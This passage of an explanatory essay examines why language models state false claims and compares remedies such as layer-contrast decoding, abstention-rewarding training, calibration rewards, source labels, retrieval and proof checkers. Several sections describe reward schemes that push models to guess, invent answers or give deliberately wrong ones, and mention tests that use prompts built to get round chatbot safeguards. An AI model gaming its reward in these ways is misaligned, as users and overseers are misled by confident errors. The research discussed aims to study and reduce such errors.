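Other methods use information that the final probabilities leave out. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the activations at any layer into provisional probabilities for the next token. DoLa, a decoding method that became influential in 2024, favours tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one. If "Sydney" goes from 40% to 50% and "Canberra" from 10% to 40%, greedy decoding picks Sydney, but DoLa picks Canberra because its probability has quadrupled. The method assumes that later layers add factual knowledge to an initial guess based on common word patterns.

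*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested DoLa on ten models. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, scores rose from 26% to 32% for Llama 1, the family used in the original experiments, and from 23% to 26% for Pythia. Five other models stayed the same and three got worse. In the models whose layers the researchers examined, the probabilities of true and false answers both stayed low until rising sharply at the same layer, so earlier layers gave little information about which answer was true. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layers differently and matches or beats DoLa on two tests, but leaves free-form answers to future work.

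A more direct approach is to train a probe on the model's activations and use it to judge answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, using the same scale, on which guessing scores 0.5. Across four models, semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60 and the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. On three sets of more ordinary questions, the probes had little or no advantage over asking the model whether an answer was true.

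These probes are the only method discussed here that separated confidently held misconceptions from facts, but they were tested on answers that the researchers supplied rather than on text the models had written. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as an explanation but did not address negation, which can reveal which answers are correct in TruthfulQA. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on other datasets, and some did worse, though training on several datasets together restored much of the accuracy in most of the larger models.

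When the team used the signal to shift one model's activations towards "correct" as it generated answers, the model's error rate on TruthfulQA fell modestly, from 56% to 52%.

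## What further training can and cannot do

Post-training changes a model's probabilities, whereas a decoding rule works with the ones the model already has. Much of post-training has a different objective from pretraining.

### From matching text to earning a reward

In reinforcement learning, the training program has the model answer a question many times, gives each answer a reward, and raises the probability of answers that received higher rewards. If the true answer gets a reward of 1, the false one gets 0, and the model gives the true answer with probability q, then its average reward is q. This is highest at q = 1, whatever the claim share was in the training data.

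The usual penalty for moving away from the pretrained model keeps q below 1. If β is the strength of that penalty and r(a) is the reward for answer a, the best possible new probabilities are

p_new(a) ∝ p_old(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

When β is 0.2, the reward multiplies the odds of the true answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the model starts at a claim share of 90%, the odds rise from 9:1 to more than 1,300:1. The claim share is still in the formula, but it hardly affects the result, so premise 3 of the frequency argument fails for this question.

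The same arithmetic applies when the answer key is wrong. If it lists the false answer as correct, training raises the probability of that answer from 10% to 94%, so a false claim that was in the minority in the training data becomes the model's usual answer.

Developers cannot reward true answers to every possible question, so the effect on other questions depends on what the model generalises from the answers they do reward. Training Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions made it more truthful on the others. But a model cannot learn someone's birthday from rewards if the date appears neither in its corpus nor in the answers used to grade it.

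### Human ratings

In the most common form of training on human ratings, people compare pairs of answers, and a scoring model learns a score r such that

P(a rater prefers answer a to answer b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

That score becomes the reward, so training favours true answers only to the extent that raters recognise and prefer them. A rater who has read on several websites that Mount Bartle Frere is 1,622 metres high may mark the correct height as a mistake.

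Raters can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues give the example of WildBench, a test in which language models grade answers to real users on a ten-point scale. An answer that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer, and rewarding a model on such a scale would teach it to invent answers.

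### When guessing pays

For questions with a known answer, an automatic grader can replace the raters. The simplest rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then scores p on average, so guessing scores higher than "I don't know" even when p is 1 in 365.

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares models to a student who writes "John Smith" whenever an exam asks for a name he doesn't know. The essay attributes this habit to pretraining, claiming that pretraining doesn't penalise wrong guesses. But the pretraining loss does penalise a model for putting too much probability on the wrong token, so the comparison better fits training that rewards accuracy.

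A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L and declining scores 0, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when

p > L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

### Training models to decline

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared this with several other kinds of training. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it answered from memory. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

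| Further training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| Human preferences | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 74% |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" for questions it always missed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reward +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
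| Reward +1, 0 or −1 (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

Training the model to imitate correct answers made it wrong more often. Every example in that training set contained an answer, so the model learned to answer every question. Training with a reward of +1 or −1 also stopped the model from declining to answer, but it increased the number of right answers. Training on human preferences reduced errors on one of the four sets and increased them on the other three.

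For the fourth row, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong. The resulting model declined nearly as often as the TruthRL model, but the answers it still gave were wrong as often as before training. It was about as likely to decline a question it could have answered correctly as one it would have got wrong. The TruthRL model was much better at distinguishing the two, but 40% of its answers were still wrong. This is not surprising, because a penalty of 1 for wrong answers still rewards answering, on average, whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

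The two rewards have different effects because the training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know". Under the two-valued reward, every answer scores −1, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. Under the three-valued reward, declining is above average and becomes more probable. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is above zero and declining becomes less probable.

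This comparison can also fail because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of only wrong answers and refusals, this cancels out the size of the gap between their rewards, so a refusal that earns −0.9 when errors earn −1 is reinforced as strongly as one that earns 0. *KARL* (2026) found that such groups dominate early in training and can drive a model to decline every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that use search, sets the reward for declining a question to one minus the estimated chance that the model would answer it correctly. If that chance is 80%, declining earns 0.2. The reward falls further if the model declines more often than these estimates justify.

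The right penalty also depends on how much the model improves during training. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters was initially right on about 70% of the school mathematics problems it answered. With a penalty of about 2.9, answering was worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, but the model passed that threshold within 40 training steps and kept answering instead of learning to decline. With a penalty about three times as large, the threshold was 90%, and accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in another. Models probably pass the threshold through training less often on factual questions, because practice improves arithmetic but cannot supply facts the model has never seen.

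A fixed penalty builds a single confidence threshold into the model, but a crossword solver and a nurse need different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore proposes a method that lets users adjust the target after training.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach has the model state how confident it is and leaves the threshold to whoever reads the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

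reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². Stating the true probability, q = p, removes the second term and leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong just to state its confidence accurately.

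Some other penalties do reward deliberately wrong answers. If the reward used the logarithm of the stated probability instead of the squared difference, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. The model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

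Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text, which included both, one or neither of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. After training with a reward for correctness alone, the model was right 63.0% of the time, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. With RLCR, it was right 62.1% of the time and the gap was 0.03. Unlike the forecaster who always gives the yearly average, the RLCR model also gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in 69% of comparisons. The model trained only on correctness did so in 50%, no better than chance.

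The improvement only partly carried over to six other sets of questions, some of which test memory. The gap there was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness and 0.21 after RLCR. A user who relied on the stated confidence would still be misled fairly often. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds confidence statements that the model makes while reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also builds on the RLCR reward.

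All these methods count an answer as right if it matches the answer key. A model trained with RLCR on a key that lists outdated heights would learn to give those heights and state high confidence in them.

### Stating the scoring rule

Developers also choose between models and methods by their scores on public tests, and these scores can encourage guessing even if the training reward does not. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. They propose "open rubrics", which state in each question how the grader will score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

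The experiment used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and four of the leading models in early 2026. It tested whether each scoring method would favour a simple way of reducing errors, in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines to answer.

Each cell shows the result without the check, then with it. The error rates follow from the published scores, and the last two columns give average scores per question.

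| Model | Right, rule unstated | Wrong, rule unstated | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

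When the rule was not stated, the check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty.

The result for a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers changed the method there. Declining made no sense without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The experiment also compared scores without training any model to improve them, so it shows what an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt rather than what would happen if they did.

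All four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the check were below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

A smaller comparison shows how much a stated scoring rule can change a model's behaviour. With no stated rule, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, while the older o4-mini declined 2.6% and got 20.6% right. When the question included a rule that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini. But its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been declining questions it could not answer.

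Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. A model that responds well to stated penalties still has to estimate the stakes when someone simply asks about a dose.

### Changing the corpus

Developers can also try to change the shares of true and false claims before pretraining. Suppose a filter deletes 80% of the false texts on a question and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. If there were 90 true texts and 10 false ones, 81 true and 2 false texts remain, and the false share falls from 10% to 2.4%. But the filter has to recognise the false texts, and an outdated page on a well-written site may look like any other good page. The deleted true texts may also have contained facts that appeared nowhere else. Losing those facts adds to the errors that Kalai and Vempala's theorem predicts even for a corpus without mistakes.

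Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists deduplication and classification among the methods used to clean the training data. Deduplication also changes each claim's share of the data. If a hundred sites copy the same false page word for word, deduplication leaves one copy, but it doesn't catch a hundred pages that repeat the false claim in different words.

A second option is to give trusted sources more weight, either by repeating their texts or by multiplying their contribution to the loss. The calculation is the same as for the weighted vote among documents, except that the developer sets the weights. If 10 trusted texts give the true answer and 90 others give a false one, a weight of 9 raises the probability of the true answer to 50%, but reaching 99% requires a weight of 891. Weighting alone is therefore a poor remedy for a model that samples at random.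 With greedy decoding, any weight above 9 would be enough in this idealised case.

A third option is to keep every text and put a label naming its source in front of it. The loss is lowest when the model matches the share of each claim in each context, so the ideal model learns what each source says. If the national mapping agency always gives 1,611 metres, the model gives that height a probability near 1 after the agency's label, however many travel sites disagree. If the developer supplied the right label with each question, such a model would answer correctly every time while still matching frequencies perfectly. The experiments with invented newspapers and with arithmetic by symbolic authors suggest that networks can learn such associations, although they used much simpler data than a web corpus.

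A source label helps less on questions the source never addressed. The model would then imitate the source's style and could invent a figure the source never published.

All three methods depend on choosing the right sources. Suppose a developer trusts Queensland's official tourism site, which still gave the old height of 1,622 metres in 2026. A filter that deletes whatever contradicts the site would remove the correct height, 1,611 metres, from the corpus, and we couldn't expect a later decoding rule to recover it. Giving the site extra weight would make the old height more probable. Labels would preserve the disagreement, so the model could report both the tourism site's figure and the mapping agency's 1,611, but it would need other evidence to decide between them.

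### Error rates of current models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is an independent test of factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without web search. The October 2026 version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are lower than earlier ones and are of little use for judging how accurately models answer ordinary questions.

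The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully right, including partial answers and refusals. Even a model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. The published results also include accuracy over all questions and a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The approximate figures below combine these measures for two of the leading models in early November 2026.

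| | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Wrong among full answers given | 24% | 7% |
| Published measure of hallucination | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model tested, but it gave nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right.

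Developers could have trained their models on the published questions, but this seems to have made little difference, because scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. The scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Newer models do not always decline to answer more often. On factual questions without search, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. An earlier model in the series showed the same tendency. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on the Artificial Analysis test in June 2026 but 15th for avoiding wrong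 answers.

Some of these errors are not due to missing knowledge. In July 2026, Anthropic described a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert claims it had the information to reject, when the harm seemed low. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so the share of training texts that make such a claim does not explain these falsehoods.

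A model that often declines to answer can still make many errors when the questions are obscure enough. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview on closed-book questions in 12 languages about subjects that had a Wikipedia article in only one language. The model expressed uncertainty on 55.2% of all questions and answered 12.1% incorrectly, which is about a quarter of those it answered.

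Developers' figures can be hard to compare. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations. None of these tests records how many training texts gave each wrong answer, so their error rates combine falsehoods found in a minority of texts with popular errors and guesses.

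## What retrieval and outside checks can and cannot do

Decoding rules and post-training work with what a model has already learned. Retrieval gives the model documents when it answers a question, so the answer can include a fact that the model never learned or learned wrongly.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks for the height of Mount Bartle Frere. The model turns the question into a search query, such as "Mount Bartle Frere official height", and a search engine scores documents by how well they match the query. Some engines count shared words and give rare words more weight. Others convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and look for the closest matches. The system copies the highest-ranked passages into the model's input beside the question, and the model then generates an answer.

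Retrieval leaves the network's parameters unchanged but changes the relevant probability from p(answer | question) to p(answer | question, documents). This makes a large difference because frequency matching holds only within a context. When a text quotes a source that gives 1,611 metres and a question about the height follows, the next words are nearly always "1,611 metres". A model that matched its corpus perfectly would therefore answer correctly with the right page in its input, even if 90% of its training pages had the old height. The same sensitivity to the input is why the irrelevant bank balance led to a bad result.

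Web search can make a model much more accurate. GPT-4o, now an old model, answered about 38% of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, and OpenAI's announcement *New tools for building agents* (2025) reported 90% for a version that searched the web. This is close to the best case for search, because the people who wrote SimpleQA had to find a web page supporting each answer.

### Evidential closure

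In *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, Bouyamourn (2023) proposes a rule for what a model may say once it has evidence. He starts by observing that training text does not record which of its sentences are true. If the world were different but the texts were the same, training would produce the same model. The most likely sentence can therefore be false, and as in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, a corpus without false sentences would not prevent this. His theorems establish that training does not guarantee truth, but not how often a model will err.

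Bouyamourn's rule, evidential closure, requires everything a model asserts to mean the same as some claim for which it has evidence. A model that obeys the rule is faithful, and it is also factual if its evidence is correct. Bouyamourn outlines a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune, in which the model writes freely and a second step discards every statement that does not paraphrase a claim in the evidence.

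If the evidence is Geoscience Australia's list of mountains, this procedure keeps the height of 1,611 metres and discards both 1,622 and the invented first ascent by Malcolm Fraser. If the evidence is Queensland's tourism site, it keeps 1,622, and the model is faithful to its evidence but not factual. If the evidence includes both pages, the procedure keeps both heights and provides no way to choose between them.

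Taken literally, the rule also excludes too much. A statement that Bartle Frere is higher than some other mountain may follow from two documents without paraphrasing either. Bouyamourn says elsewhere that a model can make as many true claims as its evidence entails. That limit is looser, but enforcing it would require checking inferences as well as paraphrases.

### Repetition among retrieved documents

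With retrieval, the more common claim can still dominate, but in a smaller set of texts. Suppose 900 pages give the old height and 100 give the new one, and a search engine returns five of them at random. There is a 59% chance that none of the five gives the new height, and less than a 1% chance that most of them give it. Real search engines rank pages, so an official page may come first, but pages repeating a widely copied figure may also fill all five places.

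When the retrieved pages disagree, the model's answer depends on how it treats their sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open-weight models using 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Since everything was invented, the model could not rely on its memory. The researchers measured the effect of naming the sources as

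source preference = P(A | both sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

where A is one of the two versions.

All the models favoured a claim with a named source over one without. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. Nothing in the input showed which version was true, yet when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%.

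Repetition reversed the ranking when the researchers compared one table from a government agency with a social media claim that they presented in three ways.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in source preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two users | 33.9 |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30.0 |
| One copy of the table, naming two users | 6.2 |

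When the social media claim appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's version. When it appeared only once, they kept to the government's version, even though two users still vouched for the social media claim. A careful reader would do the opposite, giving some weight to a second witness but none to a second copy of the same testimony. The models responded to the amount of text, as one would expect from the frequency argument.

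Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to respond to a repeated table with the same probabilities the original model gave when the table appeared once. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the original preference for the more credible source. They point out that deleting duplicates would also work in this experiment. Removing duplicates from the web is harder because pages repeat a claim in different words, and some of those pages are independent confirmations that a system should keep.

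In the tests, models chose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning first. They may behave differently when they reason before answering or when one answer is implausible.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A retrieved page can also conflict with the answer a model would give without it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues asked 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. After each answer, they told the model that a news outlet had given another figure and asked again. The figure was either the true value or a third, half, two times or three times that value. The 132 outlets varied in popularity and, separately, in how reliable experts had rated them.

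An outlet's reliability had almost no effect on how much the models changed their answers, although a good reader would change an answer more for a reliable outlet than for an unreliable one. In comparisons of two outlets giving the same figure for the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet in 51% to 52% of cases, where chance gives 50%. The size of the change correlated about twice as strongly with an outlet's popularity as with its reliability, but both correlations were tiny.

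The models did little better at recognising which figures would improve their answers. Their first answer was wrong in 63.5% of nearly 670,000 trials. After a wrong first answer, they moved towards the truth about as often as away from it (21.3% and 22.1% of all trials), and otherwise left the answer unchanged. When the first answer was right, they abandoned it more than a fifth of the time. Newer and larger models were better at keeping correct answers. When shown a wrong figure, GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53%. But newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

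This seems to conflict with the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. The likely explanation is that a government registry is obviously different from an anonymous username, while telling two newspapers apart requires knowing their track records. But not knowing those records is only part of the problem. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each outlet first, the ratings agreed moderately well with those of experts (a correlation of 0.41), but the models made limited use of their own ratings when they revised their answers. This prompt produced a small but real improvement.

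Models also used outside figures best on the question sets where their memory was already most accurate. This is discouraging for retrieval, whose main purpose is to help where memory fails. However, the experiment tested single sentences of hearsay, while a search engine usually returns several full pages that a model can compare. Presenting the figure as a retrieved snippet made little difference in the two models tested this way.

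An unreliable source can still influence a model's answer when the model has been told to ignore it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised two documents after being told to ignore the unreliable one. In one setting, the unreliable document still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### False claims published in bulk

Some publishers now try to fill search results with their own material. The best-known is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites. According to Mezha.Media's *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше*, the network published around 3.6 million items in 2024, and its sites are so awkward to use that researchers suspect they are meant for AI systems. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses.

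NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, carried out that audit and runs regular tests of the same kind. It picks ten false claims circulating in the news. Mediafax's *Cele mai populare 10 chatbot-uri cu inteligență artificială furnizează utilizatorilor informații false* explains that NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and with a prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The results therefore measure how well chatbots resist known falsehoods under pressure, not how often they make errors in ordinary use.

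In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the false claim 35% of the time, compared with 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) links the rise to the adoption of live web search. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* adds that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 but never in 2025. The share of responses that neither repeated the claim nor declined rose from 51% to 65%, but the error rate among answers given also rose, from 26% to 35%. Search seems to have made the chatbots answer more questions, including many they should have declined, although the claims and the models also changed between the two tests.

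One claim in the 2025 test was that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fake report in the style of a Romanian broadcaster, with an AI-generated recording of his voice. Six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact, and several cited the Pravda network. Blocking the network's sites only partly solves the problem. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 but then began to use the network's posts on a Russian social media platform.

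The rate has since improved to just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the narrative about three quarters of the time, with muddled answers counted as failures. They also failed less often than ordinary search engines, which were counted as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either.

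The comparison with search engines matters for the frequency argument because it suggests that a single good document can sometimes outweigh many bad ones. A model that only passed on its search results could hardly do better than the list of links. In one case, however, ChatGPT noted that the reported signatures on a Taiwanese petition appeared to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish, and said a chatbot had found and summarised the debunking.

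Retrieval can correct a model only if a reliable source exists. In a working paper, Morgan Wack and others found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. These conditions are typical of the first hours after an event, when the false story is already online and reporters are still checking. The shortage of reliable sources can be permanent on topics where a government suppresses other views, which is why the developers of TildeOpen filter Russian-language training text on those topics.

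### Misreading a true source

A system can also retrieve an accurate page and misreport it. If s is the share of retrieved claims that are false and m is the chance of misreporting a true one, the error rate is roughly

s + (1 − s) · m,

since a garbled falsehood is seldom true. Better sources reduce s and do nothing about m.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) measured something close to m for the summaries that a Gemini model writes from retrieved pages and Google shows above its search results. They entered 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had another language model compare each claim with the pages cited for it. The cited pages fully supported 84.6% of the claims and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms. They contradicted 2.7%, conflicted with each other on 1.4% and did not address 7.0%. According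 to one overview, Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but its source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The sites that Google cited were more credible on average than those in the ordinary results for the same query, but the quality of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the overviews reported them. If 5% of the claims on retrieved pages were false and the system misreported 2.7% of the rest, about 7.6% of its claims would be false. Even if every claim on those pages were true, 2.7% of the system's claims would still be false. The 7.0% are harder to interpret because they violate evidential closure, but some may be true statements from the model's memory or from pages that Google consulted without citing.

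Citations also cover less of an answer than they seem to. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined overviews on medical questions and could check only about half of 24,060 statements against a cited source. One overview told a user to keep a child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

The largest audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, counted both kinds of failure. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran it with the BBC, and journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In October 2025, the EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. That figure includes missing and misleading attributions, which affected 31% of the answers, so it is not an error rate, though it is often taken for one. Major inaccuracies, including outdated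 information, affected 20%. Gemini had the worst result, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its attributions. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports similar results from a Polish replication in January 2026.

A newer British test found fewer falsehoods and many outdated facts. For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that none repeated the main misinformation on sensitive civic topics. But TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists some confident mistakes. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the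 weekly payment to asylum seekers, more than a year after it had risen to £9.95. A filter that removes propaganda would not remove the old pages behind such answers.

### Calculators, code and databases

Some checks don't depend on written claims, so the share of those claims that are true doesn't affect the result. GPT-3 got the product of 1241 and 123 wrong, but a model that sends the two numbers to a calculator would get it right even if every page on the web had the wrong product.

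The model still has to choose the calculation. In Full Fact's test, Gemini tried to work out how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, to get 12,210. It should also have subtracted the arrivals on 1 August, which the total included. A calculator would not have prevented this error, because the subtraction itself was correct.

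Running a program is a similar check. If a model writes code to sort a list, a computer can run it on a thousand lists and compare the results with the correct order. This catches most mistakes, though a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody tried.

A database is a weaker check because its entries are also claims that someone made. But it keeps a single record for each question, so a thousand copies of a mountain's old height elsewhere don't affect the result. The record is only as reliable as the agency that maintains it, and a model can still retrieve the wrong mountain's record.

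### An unreliable generator with a sound checker

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee. In a language such as Lean, an author writes every step of a mathematical proof explicitly enough for a program to check it against a small set of logical rules. The program rejects any proof with a gap, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 0.001, which is 99.3% for 5,000 attempts. The checker discards the failures, so the user sees only a correct proof. If every attempt fails, the system abstains. The system is therefore reliable when it gives an answer, even though 99.9% of the model's attempts are wrong.

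The checker has to be very good for this to work. If it wrongly accepts a fraction f of the bad proofs, the share of bad proofs among those it accepts is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

If f is also one in a thousand, half of the accepted proofs are wrong, but if f is one in a million, only one in a thousand of them is wrong. A second language model judging the proofs will rarely be accurate enough to filter such a poor generator, and it may share the generator's errors, as the panels of voting models did.

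AlphaProof, an older Google DeepMind system, applied the method to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It used a language model to propose proof steps and Lean to check them. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved, but it took up to three days on a problem. Mathematicians gave its proofs full marks.

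The problems were new, so the model could not have copied these proofs from its training text. Its mistakes along the way don't matter, because Lean checks only the finished proof. But people had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and Lean could not check whether a formal statement meant the same as the original problem.

### Facts that no program can check

These checks work because the answer follows from rules and inputs that the computer already has. A mountain's height has to be surveyed, so a program can confirm that 1,611 is the figure in the national list, that the list is newer than the tourism page and that the model copied the number correctly, but not that the figure is right. A person's birthday, the cause of a fire and the right dose of a drug also depend on evidence from outside the computer, such as trials in patients for the dose. For most of what people look up,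 the best available check is a comparison with records that other people made.

Measurement can sometimes replace testimony. Bouyamourn extends his rule to models that receive sensor data. These models would be factual if the sensors and the program that interprets them were accurate. A drone could survey Bartle Frere, for example, but no instrument can now observe the first ascent in 1886. A recording of what a politician said is good evidence only while forgeries are rare or easy to detect, and the fake audio of Grosu shows that this is no longer the case.
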